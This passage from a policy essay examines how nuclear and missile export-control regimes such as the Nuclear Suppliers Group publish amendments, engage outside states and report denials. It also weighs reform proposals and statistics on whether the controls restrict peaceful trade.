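|---|---|---|---|
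| Guidelines | Public | Public | Public |
| Control lists | Public | Public | Public |
| Annual statements | After many plenaries | After many plenaries | Yes, from the chair |
| Meeting dates | Plenary usually known | Plenary usually known | Month of next plenary announced |
| Agendas | Closed, apart from a description of a typical plenary | Closed | Closed |
| National positions | Closed | Closed | Closed |
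| Denials | Members only | Members only | Members only |
| Reasons for refusing applicants | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Who blocked a decision | Closed | Closed | Closed |

"Closed" means that the regime publishes nothing, but a government can still announce its own position. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, for example, China said in January 2019 that India would have to sign the NPT before China let it into the NSG. Delegates also talk to researchers. What outsiders know about a blocked decision therefore depends on which governments choose to talk, and those governments may have their own reasons for doing so.

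The NSG also gives more reasons for its decisions than its critics usually acknowledge. Its notice *NSG Part 1 & 2 Control Lists Updated* (2023) links to two documents explaining that year's changes. One of them, *Explanation and Comparison Table of Changes* (2023), sets the old and new wording side by side and has a column headed "Reason for Amendment". It shows, for instance, that an entry on catalysts for making heavy water now covers only "wet-proofed" ones. The complaint that members never explain their lists is therefore out of date, at least for recent amendments. However, the table does not explain older entries, and outside states see it only after the members have agreed to the changes.

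### How one entry changed in 2025

A turboexpander chills a gas by letting it expand through a turbine. Industry uses turboexpanders to liquefy gases, but a plant can also use them to make heavy water by distilling very cold hydrogen. Entry 4.A.3 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list covers some of them, and the members amended it in 2025. In slides for a briefing at the 2026 NPT conference, the group explained that it had lowered the entry's range of outlet temperatures to match how the machines operate. It had also added helium, so a manufacturer whose machines handle helium may now need an export licence.

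Changes like this usually begin in the Technical Experts Group, where nuclear scientists and other specialists from member governments draft entries. According to Reitmann, not every member takes part regularly, and some send diplomats instead of specialists. The experts report to the Consultative Group, where diplomats and officials prepare the decisions of the annual plenary. All these meetings are closed.

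An outside state could have written to the chair about turboexpanders at this stage, since the NSG says it will answer technical questions. But it had no particular reason to write, because it couldn't have known that anyone had proposed a change. Companies in member states had a better chance of being heard. The NSG has held workshops for its members and industry representatives they nominate, most recently in April 2024, partly to hear how nuclear technology and business practices were changing. A manufacturer in an outside state had no member government to nominate it.

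The plenary itself was public knowledge. A South African newspaper reported that it took place in Cape Town from 21 to 25 July 2025 (Buthelezi, 2025, *South Africa warns of nuclear weapons risk*), and the host government published its foreign minister's welcome (Lamola, 2025, *Nuclear Suppliers Group Plenary meeting*). An outside state could therefore know where and when the members were meeting, but not that they were about to change the entry on turboexpanders.

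An outside state could read the new wording once the Nuclear Suppliers Group had put a notice on its website, headed "NSG Part 2 Control List Updated - July 2025". Adherents, the outside states that have promised to follow the guidelines, did not have to watch for the notice, because the group's chair has a formal mandate to tell them about updates. But the members had agreed on the wording by then. An outside state that objected would have had to persuade one member to reopen the matter, and then all 48 to agree on something else.

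The IAEA published the change on 21 April 2026, nearly nine months after the plenary. The NSG now sends its amendments to the agency every three years, and this batch covered 2023 to 2025. Anyone who relied on the IAEA's circulars would have learned of a July 2023 amendment about 33 months late. The website is now the practical source for current rules, although INFCIRC/254 is still the official publication.

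Each member may put a change into force when it appears on the website or wait for the IAEA's version. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC (2014), writes that members are supposed to act as soon as possible after approval, but they can be slow. *Export regulations revised to reflect nuclear group changes*, a notice from the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that the US Commerce Department adopted amendments from June 2019 and June 2022 together in August 2023. The European Union's update of November 2025 drew on the NSG's dual-use list of July 2024, so it missed the turboexpander amendment. Countries that copy the European list will adopt that amendment even later.

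The public may also get a formal chance to comment when a member changes its national law. Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, listed earlier amendments linked to the NSG in its *Proposal to Amend the Nuclear Non-proliferation Import and Export Control Regulations*, asked for views on its plans and promised to publish a summary of the responses. Britain gave exporters advance notice of other NSG changes in the ECJU's *Upcoming updates to the UK strategic export control list* (2025). Comments at this point may affect how one country applies an entry, but they can't alter what the members have agreed. An outside state need not copy the new entry, though its list will then differ from the one its suppliers use.

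Members can also make decisions between plenaries, which leaves no plenary date to watch for. In December 2009 they adopted one this way, through what the US Bureau of Industry and Security called "silent approval procedures", and the Bureau put it into force in 2014. Under such a procedure, a proposal normally passes if nobody objects before a deadline.

A few weeks of public comment on turboexpanders before the plenary would probably have done no harm. The machines were already on the list, and the members were partly correcting a temperature that did not match real equipment. Manufacturers outside the group might have given them useful information. Open consultation would be much harder for an item that was not yet controlled and that a weapons programme had just begun to buy.

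### What confidentiality protects

Members have good reason to discuss gaps in their controls privately until they have closed them. British officials, for example, worked out from the inverter orders that Pakistan was pursuing uranium enrichment with centrifuges. A public notice would have told Pakistan what Britain knew and pointed other would-be proliferators to a useful component that most governments did not yet control.

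However, this reason justifies confidentiality for less time than it seems to. The NSG publishes an amendment as soon as the members agree on it, but national law may follow years later. In the meantime, a buyer who reads the website learns that the members consider an item dangerous and that some of them have not yet controlled it. Governments can still use their catch-all powers to stop a suspicious sale. But if the members can accept a gap of four years after publication, as with the American rules, they could probably also accept a few weeks' notice of a routine amendment.

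The case for keeping individual denials confidential is stronger. When a Wassenaar member refuses an export from the more sensitive part of the dual-use list, it should tell the other members within 60 days. The notice should give the names and addresses of the buyer and any middlemen, the quantity, the stated use and the reason for the refusal. Publishing it would warn the buyer and show competing exporters which customer to approach. The members advise showing such information only to authorised officials.

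For less sensitive dual-use goods, Wassenaar members report refusals only as totals, twice a year. The reports give the destination country, the item, the number of licences refused and the reason, but need not name any buyer. Members could publish these figures, perhaps grouped by region where a single refusal would identify a company, but the confidentiality clause covers them too. Some governments would no doubt find it awkward to disclose publicly how often they turn down another state's companies, but that concern is diplomatic and has little to do with protecting intelligence.

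Such figures would also help the members defend themselves. They write in INFCIRC/539 that almost all their refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside IAEA inspection. If this is right, it is one of their best answers to the charge that they hold back peaceful technology. Outside states have to take it on trust, because the members do not publish the denials that would prove it. The European Commission already publishes the overall share of EU exports that its member states refuse, so publishing totals is evidently possible.

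Closed data also affects how members apply a public rule. In its guidelines, the Nuclear Suppliers Group asks suppliers to show restraint in selling the most sensitive nuclear technology, especially to a state where more than one member has refused dual-use exports to companies or institutes there. That state's government can read the rule but can't look up whether it applies, so, like a wrongly suspected factory, it can't answer the charge. The claim that only the conversations are secret is weakest here.

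The members' own reason for confidentiality, that it allows frank discussion, is harder to judge. A government may find it easier to drop an objection when the public at home can't see it do so, which matters because decisions require consensus. The British fear of losing France over a newspaper article suggests that this was a real concern in 1975. But confidentiality does not guarantee agreement, as Wassenaar's failed proposals show. Reitmann contrasts the NSG with the IAEA's General Conference, which streams its plenary sessions live, and thinks the group's secrecy has left outsiders with a poor understanding of what it does. The comparison is a little unfair, since diplomats at the IAEA also do much of their bargaining in private.

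Even if frankness requires closed meetings, the NSG could still publish its agendas. It already describes a typical plenary agenda in INFCIRC/539, and it could publish the headings of the real one, leaving out any item that would tip off a buyer. Members can also give reasons once they have made a decision, as the NSG's tables of amendments show. They are less forthcoming on more contentious subjects. In 2024 they completed a five-year review of enrichment technology and commercial practices, and Tropepi told the NPT conference that it had found no need to change the arrangements in the guidelines. He did not explain why. Critics most suspect the suppliers of protecting their own business when it comes to enrichment, so a summary of the reasoning would have been more useful there than in the entry on turboexpanders.

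Reitmann reports that some members oppose any further increase in transparency. Because the NSG decides by consensus, those members can in effect block it for the whole group.

### Denials and the IAEA

The members have not agreed to share their denial notifications even with the IAEA, although a run of refused orders for pumps or inverters could help its inspectors decide where to look for hidden nuclear work. Many governments already report their exports of specialised nuclear equipment to the agency under an additional agreement on inspections, but those reports do not cover refused orders.

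According to Reitmann, the IAEA has long wanted the members' denial notifications, but some members worry that the agency would not keep the commercial details secure. That is a reasonable concern about any large organisation with staff from many countries. But the agency already handles confidential information about the nuclear plants it inspects, and the members could remove prices and the exporter's name before passing a notification on. Most of the other arguments for secrecy don't apply, since giving a notification to inspectors in confidence does not warn the buyer. The members write in INFCIRC/539 that they fully support efforts to help the IAEA detect undeclared nuclear activities, and denial notifications are among the most useful evidence they could give it.

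## The reformers' case for more outreach and for adherence without a seat

Some supporters of the supplier regimes think the members have a good case but explain it poorly. Reitmann (2023), in *Reforming the 'London Club'*, described two common misperceptions about the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG): that its guidelines favour its own members, and that its members refuse exports in order to discriminate. He proposed correcting them with better publications and more contact with outside states.

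Reitmann wants small states outside the group to adhere to its guidelines without taking a seat. He does not propose a much larger group, because every new member brings another veto. Most outside states are small countries with neither the resources for a seat nor any interest in one, but they matter because sensitive goods pass through their ports. The smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan reportedly used more than 30 shipping points to supply nuclear weapons programmes in Libya and North Korea.

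SIPRI has made similar proposals for the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). In December 2024 it went a little further and suggested that all the regimes create opportunities for "substantive input from non-participants". This would give outside governments a chance to affect decisions rather than just hear about them at briefings. Hardly any outreach so far has offered that chance.

### What happens at outreach events

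The NSG held its first international seminar in Vienna on 7 and 8 October 1997 and a second in New York in April 1999. In an account of the group that the IAEA circulated in May 2026, the members write that such events let outside states and non-governmental organisations ask questions, raise topics and exchange views. They mention no guideline or list entry that changed as a result.

In 2004 the members agreed to hold more joint events with outside states, but Maletta and colleagues report that the group held them only occasionally, and only until 2014. Most contact has been with one government at a time. Each year the chair and the heads of the working bodies visit applicants, suppliers outside the group and other interested states. The hosts can describe their own export controls, ask for advice and presumably complain. But the chair cannot change the guidelines and can only report complaints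 to the other members.

The NSG also holds side events at NPT conferences. It held one in May 2015 and another, with the Zangger Committee, on 15 May 2026. The group's slides from the 2026 event covered why export controls exist, how the members update the lists and which good-practice guides they offer. The slides also mentioned the amendment on turboexpanders, but the members had adopted it ten months earlier, so the audience could ask about it but not affect it.

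The seminar in Cape Town in July 2025 probably came closer to a conversation. During the week of the annual plenary, the members met African states that were applying the guidelines or considering it. Tropepi, speaking for the group at the 2026 NPT conference, called the seminar "collective and interactive" and said its purpose was to share experiences. Neither he nor the members' account names the countries that came or describes what they asked for. The host, South Africa, is the NSG's only African member, as the chair notes in the group's *Chair's Corner*. The African guests were in town the week the members amended the dual-use list, but there is no sign that they took part in that decision.

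The MTCR has worked with outside states for about as long. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Missile Technology* (2001), it has sponsored workshops and seminars since 1996 for members and invited guests to explore ways of improving export controls. It also held a technical outreach meeting in 2016. Much of its other outreach consists of visits by the chair. Headlines in the MTCR's *News* record 14 visits between about 2016 and 2023: three to Israel, two each to Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Singapore, and one each to Chile, Jordan, Malaysia, Oman and the United Arab Emirates.

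Pakistan is the most interesting of the countries the chairs visited. They first went after India had joined the MTCR in 2016, and again after the October 2017 plenary. *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Alberque and Wright 2021) names Pakistan's missile programme among those that prompted the G7 to create the regime, so the chairs were visiting one of its original targets as well as a possible adherent. Pakistan's officials could make their case to the chairs, but only the members could act on it.

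The Wassenaar Arrangement has the most regular programme. Its *Outreach* page puts the number of outreach partners at 45 and describes two regular events in Vienna, a briefing on the results of each plenary and a technical briefing on changes to the control lists. At the technical briefing on 16 June 2025, experts from France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States explained significant changes from the previous two years, and several partners described their own export controls. The head of Wassenaar's secretariat also spoke at a seminar in Tokyo in February 2026 and to UN disarmament fellows from 24 countries that June.

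These briefings help officials who have to apply a list, because they can ask a specialist what an entry means. But the briefings come after the members have made their decisions, so the partners can influence only how they apply those decisions themselves.

The Tokyo event is the Asian Export Control Seminar, which Japan organises every year and representatives of the NSG and the MTCR also attend. About 150 officials from some 30 countries and regions came in February 2023, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Implementing Appropriate Export Controls on Nuclear-Related Items and Technologies* (2024). They discussed outreach to industry and universities and how to strengthen export controls in Asia. Participants compare practices at the seminar but do not vote on control lists.

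Training offered by individual members may matter more than any of this. SIPRI reports that many states that took part in American and European Union programmes later adopted the regimes' standards and control lists. Such training gives a government more help than a briefing does, but the government is still applying rules that others wrote.

### How a state adheres to the NSG guidelines

A small trading country with a busy port could adhere to the guidelines without any member's approval. Its government would write to the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it will follow them, and say the letter is for publication. The agency would publish the letter as an information circular, and the NSG would add the country to a list on its website.

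Keeping the promise is harder, because the country needs a law that requires export licences, control lists that match the NSG's, officials who can assess a buyer and customs staff who can recognise a listed pump. It has to refuse trigger-list items, such as reactor parts, to non-nuclear-weapon states without full-scope safeguards, and it has to update its lists when the members amend theirs. But a country that has already copied the NSG's lists to comply with Resolution 1540 has done most of this work before it writes the letter.

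A state that adheres to the guidelines without joining the group gains rather little. The Nuclear Suppliers Group offers to keep adherents informed of changes to the guidelines and lists. When an adherent buys dual-use goods, the seller's government need not ask it to promise to seek consent before re-exporting them. Adherence also helps a state that later applies for membership.

An adherent cannot attend the members' meetings, vote or see denial notifications. This last restriction weakens the controls. If a member refuses to sell a vacuum pump to a suspicious factory, the factory may order a similar one from a dealer in an adherent country. Under the no-undercut rule, a second member would have to consult the first before approving the sale. The adherent's licensing officer wouldn't know about the refusal and could unknowingly undercut it while following every published guideline. Clearer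 outreach material would not fix this. The members could warn trusted adherents about particular buyers, although every extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

Only six states have written the letter. Three of them, Israel, India and Pakistan, never joined the NPT, and they have promised to require full-scope safeguards of their customers while refusing such safeguards themselves. Jordan, Namibia and the United Arab Emirates are closer to the kind of state Reitmann has in mind.

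The Emirates declared its adherence in writing in January 2022, and no other state has done so since. Still, DIRCO's *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), which South Africa's foreign ministry issued after the Cape Town meeting, welcomed "the increasing adherence of States". That can be right only if it counts governments that use the guidelines without declaring it. There are certainly more of these than there are declared adherents. According to Maletta and colleagues, the NSG's chair reported in 2015 that 15 outreach partners had fully harmonised their systems with the guidelines and lists, and that 79 UN members had adopted nuclear control lists. The 79 may well include the group's own 48 members.

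A government might copy the lists and never write to the IAEA because the lists are free, and writing would mean making a public promise in exchange for notices it can already read on the website.

### The missile regime's two kinds of adherent

The MTCR introduced an official procedure for adherence in 2014. By December 2022 only three states had used it, according to SIPRI. The MTCR's *Message on the Occasion of the 35th Anniversary*, which the members adopted that October, names them as Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia. Estonia and Latvia are in the European Union and already applied the MTCR's list through the EU's common list, so they had to change little to adhere.

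Kazakhstan had more to decide. MTCR chairs visited it twice in about 2016, and it may have adhered only afterwards, since a headline from about 2017 on the chair's contact with adherents names only Estonia and Latvia. If so, this is one of the better signs that a visit can help persuade a government, though Kazakhstan was already an NSG member and familiar with export controls.

Alberque and Wright distinguish these recognised adherents from China and Israel, which have only declared that they follow the guidelines. In 2001 the US Department of Commerce described Israel as a unilateral adherent that applied MTCR-type controls. The department mentioned China only as a possible supplier outside the regime and as a country whose companies or agencies the United States had sanctioned over missile transfers. Since the MTCR does not check compliance, the value of a state's own declaration depends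 largely on whether other governments believe it.

| | NSG adherents | Recognised MTCR adherents | Self-declared MTCR adherents |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Israel, India, Pakistan, Namibia, Jordan, United Arab Emirates | Estonia, Kazakhstan, Latvia | China, Israel |
| How they declare it | Letter to the IAEA, which publishes it | Official procedure since 2014 | Their own announcement |
| Contact with the regime | Notices of changes to the lists | Some contact with the chair | Visits by the chair, in Israel's case |
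| Vote on the rules | No | No | No |
| Denial notifications | No | No | No |

Adherence to the MTCR can lead to a seat, but it does not have to. The Commerce Department's examples in 2001 also included South Korea, which is now a member, and Romania, which is not.

American law gives adherent status some commercial value. Under an act for the 1991 fiscal year, the United States can impose sanctions on foreign companies over certain transfers of missile goods to countries that do not adhere to the MTCR. A supplier therefore has a reason to prefer customers in adherent countries, although a country that only declares its adherence may not meet the American definition. SIPRI wants the members to offer adherents more benefits and to keep in regular touch with them. It imagines a future MTCR with many adherents and "more inclusive processes", but does not say what adherents could decide.

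### What reform would take

Reitmann published his proposals a week before the NSG's July 2023 plenary. He wrote that coalitions of members could carry out several of them without consensus, though he did not say which, and that if influential governments took the lead, the rest might in effect follow. The middle column below is an inference from how the group works. A government can publish its own material and a chair can meet whomever it likes, but a document in the group's name normally needs every member's agreement.

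| Reitmann's proposal | Needs consensus? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| List all adherents on the website | Probably | Done |
| Write clearer material for outside states, industry and civil society | Yes, for the group's own documents | Little change to the main explanatory paper |
| Hold more events led by the chair | Mostly not | Partly done |
| Arrange exchanges between adherents and states considering it | No | Cape Town seminar went some way |
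| Offer a template letter and a guide to the legal changes | Not if a few members write them | No template on the adherence page |
| Publish plenary agendas | Yes | Not done |
| Publish national statements from the plenary | Not for a government's own | South Africa published its minister's speech |
| Announce when all the group's bodies meet | Yes | Usually known for the plenary only |

The list of adherents is the clearest success. Reitmann complained that the letters were hard to find in the IAEA's archive, and he thought wary governments would rather hear about adherence from their peers than from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The table of six adherents on the NSG's website seems to be a recent addition, because the same page apparently lacked it in April 2024. Whether the members were responding to Reitmann is unknown.

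They made less progress with their explanatory paper. Reitmann had objected to its 12 pages of big paragraphs and "clunky language". The main text of the 2026 edition is 13 pages long and still covers the plenaries one by one. Tropepi described the revision as an update of factual outcomes from recent activities, which is roughly accurate.

A template letter would take almost no work to produce. The IAEA already provides one, with a guide, for states that want to replace an outdated type of safeguards agreement. Any NSG member could draft an equivalent for adherence and post it on its own foreign ministry's website.

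Reitmann suggests that announcing meeting dates would let outside states send their views to a member government while it was still preparing a proposal. He has since written, in a 2025 brief, that the Consultative Group meets at least twice a year, in April and November, but outside states can make little use of those dates without the agenda.

Reitmann blames the lack of progress on a handful of states, whose objections he calls unsubstantiated. He expected China and Russia in particular to resist, and he thinks both spread false claims about export controls to weaken support for Western restrictions on the two countries. He may be right about how they would vote, though China has asked at the UN for the regimes to be more transparent. Outsiders can't check, because the NSG does not reveal who blocks a proposal.

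Another, more cautious objection is that relations between Russia and the West are so poor that members should stick to routine business and avoid putting the group at risk. Reitmann replies that staying silent leaves the group's critics unanswered. Maletta and colleagues found that members had failed several times since 2022 to agree even on a routine public statement after the plenary. The Cape Town meeting ended with four short paragraphs in the chair's name. Some chairs have said more on their own page of the NSG's website, where they can post largely at their own discretion. This is a small example of the reform without consensus that Reitmann recommended.

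SIPRI's proposals for the MTCR face the same obstacle. In 2022 it pointed out that the MTCR, unlike the other regimes, published no guidance or good-practice documents to help outside states apply its rules. It recommended that the members write such documents and share them with adherents, report on meetings more consistently and produce a regular newsletter on the subjects they were discussing. It also suggested that they explore majority voting for a limited set of decisions. That would stop one government from holding up minor changes, but the members would have to adopt it by consensus, so any government that wanted to keep its veto could block the change.

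Alberque and Wright call small reforms "low-hanging fruit" but say that nobody ever carries them out, and they expect such reforms to take years and probably fail. Their first priority is a permanent secretariat for the MTCR, partly because some outside states regard France, which handles the regime's administration, as biased. They also suggest larger changes, such as a global agreement within the United Nations that would absorb the MTCR. They think the members are unlikely to accept these changes but hope that discussing them would make the modest reforms look easier. Maletta and colleagues are sceptical of moving such work to the UN, where they expect governments would find it even harder to reach timely decisions on technology.

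### Does better information win acceptance?

Reitmann assumes that outside states distrust the NSG partly because they misunderstand it. No doubt some do. A government that thinks members are exempt from the guidelines is mistaken, and a short, clear leaflet could correct the mistake.

But some of the critics are members of the group. South Africa has chaired it twice. Its foreign minister, Lamola, opened the 2025 plenary by video and called rigorous export controls "a profound moral imperative". He also urged the members to resist "unwarranted restrictions and conditionalities, particularly on developing countries". He argued that if suppliers did not interfere with the right to peaceful nuclear technology, outside states would feel reassured and use the guidelines voluntarily. Lamola thus expects governments to judge the suppliers by what they are willing to sell, and explanations would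 not make up for unfair refusals.

South Africa's position did not soften after it handed over the chair. At the NPT conference on 5 May 2026, South Africa (2026) associated itself with the statements of the Non-Aligned Movement and the African Group. In *Statement on Behalf of the African Group*, Lawal (2026) had stressed the right of the treaty's parties to participate "without discrimination". We can learn little from this about the Cape Town seminar, since regional groups tend to repeat agreed phrases from one conference to the next. But it suggests that a state can keep making the complaint even after a good deal of contact with the NSG.

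Critics outside the group can be well informed too. Maletta and colleagues quote Egypt's 2022 submission to the UN, in which Egypt rejects making an additional protocol a condition of peaceful cooperation. An additional protocol is an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access to information and sites. The NSG's guidelines call for one, or an approved regional alternative, before a member supplies enrichment or reprocessing technology. Egypt understands this condition and objects to it, so a clearer explanation would not help.

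Voting on China's peaceful-uses resolutions at the UN seems at first to weaken the reformers' case for outreach. Support rose between 2021 and 2024 despite, as SIPRI observes, the members' efforts to explain themselves. Jordan, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had all received visits from MTCR chairs, yet all voted for the 2024 text, although Singapore and the Emirates abstained on its sharpest paragraph.

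However, the votes are a poor test of outreach. The NSG held its Cape Town seminar only after the 2024 vote. China was also doing its own outreach at a much higher level. According to Maletta and colleagues, China and 53 African countries signed a declaration at a Beijing summit in September 2024 that committed them to support the resolution. Nine of the 15 states that newly voted for it that year were African, though two other African states stopped voting for it. Many supporters were also protesting against sanctions and American technology controls, which technical briefings were unlikely to address. The totals show that the existing outreach did not prevent support from growing, but not how the vote would have gone without any.

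The reformers can point out that many of the states that voted for the resolution, including four of the NSG's six adherents, apply the regimes' lists at home. A government can evidently resent the suppliers and still use their lists. That use matters more than the resentment for stopping a smuggled pump, because customs officers do the same job whatever their country's ambassador says at the UN.

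But this does not show that outreach persuaded anyone, because countries have other reasons to adopt the lists. Resolution 1540 requires controls, the lists are free, and Western governments offer training to countries that adopt them. A country can also write a list into its law without its officials enforcing it. A fair test would compare similar countries with and without outreach, and look at what their licensing offices did as well as how their diplomats voted, but nobody seems to have run one.

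Better information will probably help willing governments apply the lists, but it is much less likely to convince those governments that they should have had no say in writing them. SIPRI's suggestion of substantive input at least addresses that complaint. The members could start by showing adherents draft amendments to existing entries, such as the one on turboexpanders, a few weeks before the plenary. Adherents have already promised to apply the amended lists, and the members would keep their vetoes.

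## Do the controls keep peaceful technology from outside states?

Members usually answer this question by citing the small share of exports they refuse. Reitmann, for instance, notes that export controls cover about 2% of the European Union's exports by value and that governments refuse 0.04%. Both figures are correct for 2022, but the 0.04% is a share of all EU exports, including goods such as cars and cheese that rarely need an export licence. For a laboratory in Pakistan that has ordered a vacuum pump, it would be more useful to know how often officials refuse goods that do need a licence, and how often they refuse them to Pakistan.

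### What the European figures count

According to the European Commission's report *on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), EU governments authorised dual-use exports worth €57.3 billion in 2022 and reported 813 refusals worth €0.98 billion. Refusals had fallen by 2024, when governments authorised €77.6 billion, or 3% of exports, and refused 487 exports worth €0.2 billion, or 0.01%, according to the 2026 edition of the report.

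The 2024 total counts authorised sales, which may not all have been shipped. Almost half of it comes from global authorisations, which let a company make repeated sales, often to several countries. Their stated values are often estimates. Another 12% comes from general authorisations, which let any exporter who meets published conditions sell without a separate decision on each buyer. Nearly all of that trade goes to ten close partners, including the United States, Britain and Japan. Reporting on the use of general authorisations is voluntary, so the total is incomplete.

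Officials check a buyer most closely when an exporter applies for an individual licence, which covers one exporter and one customer. Individual licences are therefore a better basis for comparison than all exports, or even all controlled trade.

| EU refusals as a share of | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All exports, by value | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Controlled trade, by value | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Individual licence decisions, by value | 5.4% | 0.8% |
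| Individual licence decisions, by number | 4.5% | 2.6% |

The first row comes directly from the Commission. The others are calculated from its totals, with decisions counted as authorisations plus refusals. They are approximate because some refusals may have concerned other kinds of licence. Dividing the rounded 0.04% by 2% gives one fiftieth of controlled trade, while the unrounded figures give about one sixtieth.

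By number, officials refused about one individual application in 22 in 2022 and one in 39 in 2024. The 2022 rate is more than a hundred times the figure that members quote, but about 95% of applicants still got their licence. In a 2022 reply to a UN General Assembly inquiry, the United States described its own refusal rate as "single-digit", which could mean anything from 1% to 9%.

### An average over very different buyers

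Even the higher rates are averages over countries that officials treat very differently. Suppose that half of the 2024 refusals, about 240, concerned a group of countries that received 1,000 individual licences between them. Their refusal rate would be nearly 20%, while the EU-wide rate would still be 2.6%.

Nobody outside the governments can easily tell whether any country is in that position. The European Commission breaks down authorisations by destination, but its section on refusals gives only EU-wide totals. China, whose government complains most about export controls, was the largest destination for individual licences in 2024. It accounted for €9.6 billion, or 36% of the value, up from €5.6 billion two years earlier. That counts against China's case, but it doesn't show how much more China would have bought without the controls.

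The 25 largest destinations outside the EU took 94% of the value of individual licences. Many of the remaining countries have little industry that could use such goods, but others may have tried to buy them and failed, and the authorisations don't show the difference.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) maintains that almost all refusals concern countries with uninspected nuclear programmes. If so, most developing countries have little to complain about, because officials hardly ever refuse them. But a few countries, very likely including Pakistan, would then account for nearly all the refusals and face a refusal rate far above the average. Members would say that those refusals are the purpose of the system. That is a reasonable argument about who should get the technology, and it does not depend on refusals being rare.

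### What a count of refusals leaves out

Refusal statistics miss some lost sales, because a government can only refuse a sale if the exporter applies for permission. Suppose a university in an outside state asks a German company for a pump. The company may decline at once because the paperwork would cost more than the sale would earn. After one bad experience, it may stop answering enquiries from that country altogether.

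An application can also fail without being refused. Officials may take so long that the university's grant runs out, or approve the sale on conditions the buyer can't meet. Pakistan complained to the UN about "additional cumbersome procedures" for buyers on government watch lists. If such a buyer gets its pump a year late, the sale still counts as an approval.

Stricter controls can even reduce the number of refusals, because exporters stop applying once they know they will be refused. In 2022 the EU greatly tightened its restrictions on trade with Russia. In the *Report highlights EU's approach to export controls of dual-use items* (2025), the European Commission noted that refusals had risen since 2021. By 2024 they had fallen by 40% from their 2022 level. Some of that fall may be due to companies no longer applying, though the published totals cannot show this.

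Australia, however, argued in its reply to the UN General Assembly that the regimes prevent some refusals. Officials who know what other governments have learned about a buyer can approve a sale with more confidence. Without that information, cautious officials would turn down more honest customers. This is plausible, so the controls should be compared with what 48 governments would do if each decided alone. They may restrict trade less than that, though they certainly restrict it more than having no controls would. No government has offered figures for this comparison.

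Export controls are easily confused with sanctions. An export control requires a licence for a type of good, usually whoever the buyer is, whereas a sanction restricts dealings with a particular country, company or person. Either can stop a hospital from getting a spare part, but the difference matters when judging the supplier regimes, because their members cannot lift American sanctions by changing a control list. SIPRI points to recent analyses in which sanctions often mattered more than export controls, and supplier restrictions of any kind were only one obstacle among many.

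### What governments told the UN in 2022

The first of China's resolutions on peaceful uses asked the Secretary-General to seek governments' views, including on "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries. The UN wrote to its members on 24 January 2022 and gave them until 31 May to reply. The Secretary-General's 78-page report to the General Assembly consisted of the replies and a two-paragraph introduction. UN staff did not investigate any complaint or reach any findings.

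Only 32 of the UN's 193 members replied, along with the European Union. Of the 32, 21 belonged to the NSG, so most of the evidence on whether suppliers treat outside states unfairly came from the suppliers. The other 11 were Cambodia, Cuba, Egypt, Kenya, Malaysia, Nicaragua, Pakistan, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Venezuela.

Pakistan made the most direct accusation. It wrote that "technology denials have become the norm" and that suppliers refused even basic items for health, safety and education. It also accused suppliers of abusing their catch-all powers over unlisted goods. But Pakistan named no item, supplier or date, so nobody can check its complaint. It may not have wanted to reveal what its laboratories were trying to buy. China made similar charges about catch-all controls and named sectors, such as semiconductors and biomedicine, but no individual sales.

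Cuba and Syria were much more specific. Cuba reported that in 2020 it could not obtain 32 pieces of equipment and supplies for making and testing its COVID-19 vaccines. Syria listed cobalt-60 sources for cancer treatment and spare parts for radiotherapy machines. It added that banks, insurers and shipping companies avoided dealing with it even when sanctions exempted humanitarian goods. These accounts are one-sided, but they describe real kinds of loss that a count of refused licences would miss. Cuba blamed the American embargo and Syria mostly blamed sanctions, but neither attributed a particular loss to a supplier regime's guidelines.

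Other outside states were less critical of the export-control regimes than the UN debates might suggest. Kenya wrote that export controls support the aims of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most of its proposals concerned cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and better planning at home. The Philippines did not consider the regimes an undue restriction, but it thought that controls imposed by one country for political ends could be. It gave the example of rare earth metals, whose main supplier is China.

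Several members replied that there was no evidence of undue restrictions. Spain reported that in 2020 it had refused dual-use exports worth 0.0206% of its sales outside the EU, and it concluded that no impartial observer could claim its controls had led to any undue restriction. The figure doesn't support that conclusion, because even a small number of refusals can include sales that should have been allowed.

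### "No evidence" from people who were not looking

Reitmann writes that neither the Secretary-General's report nor the 2022 review of Security Council Resolution 1540 contained evidence that export controls unnecessarily hinder peaceful trade and development. He is right about the report if "export controls" excludes sanctions and unsupported accusations don't count as evidence. Canada and the United States made the same point about the reviews of Resolution 1540 in their replies to the UN General Assembly.

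But failing to find something counts as evidence only if the search would probably have found it. The 2022 review examined how far states had put in place the controls required by Resolution 1540. A country can have excellent controls of its own and still be unable to buy a pump from anyone else. To learn whether that happens, the reviewers would have had to follow attempted purchases.

The Secretary-General's inquiry addressed the right question, but it went to foreign ministries rather than to the hospital managers, university purchasing officers and factory owners most likely to know the answer. Most governments did not reply, which could mean that they had no complaint or that they had no staff to spare. If suppliers had been refusing large numbers of ordinary hospitals under the regimes' guidelines, one of the 11 outside states would probably have given an example. The report is therefore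 some evidence against very widespread denial, but it is little evidence either way about delays, wary companies or a small number of badly treated countries.

### Do controls bring more high-technology trade?

Some members go further and claim that export controls help countries obtain technology. According to SIPRI, they cite studies that found a positive correlation between adopting export controls and trading in high-technology and dual-use goods. The suggested reason is that a supplier is more willing to sell an advanced machine to a country whose customs officers would stop it from being sent on to a weapons programme.

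A correlation alone cannot show that the controls caused the trade. Trade may instead have led to the controls, because a country that already imports and re-exports many advanced goods has more reason to write an export-control law, and its trading partners have more reason to ask for one. Wealth could also produce both, since richer countries buy more machine tools and can afford more licensing officers. And Western governments may have offered their training first to busy ports and growing electronics industries, where trade would have risen anyway.

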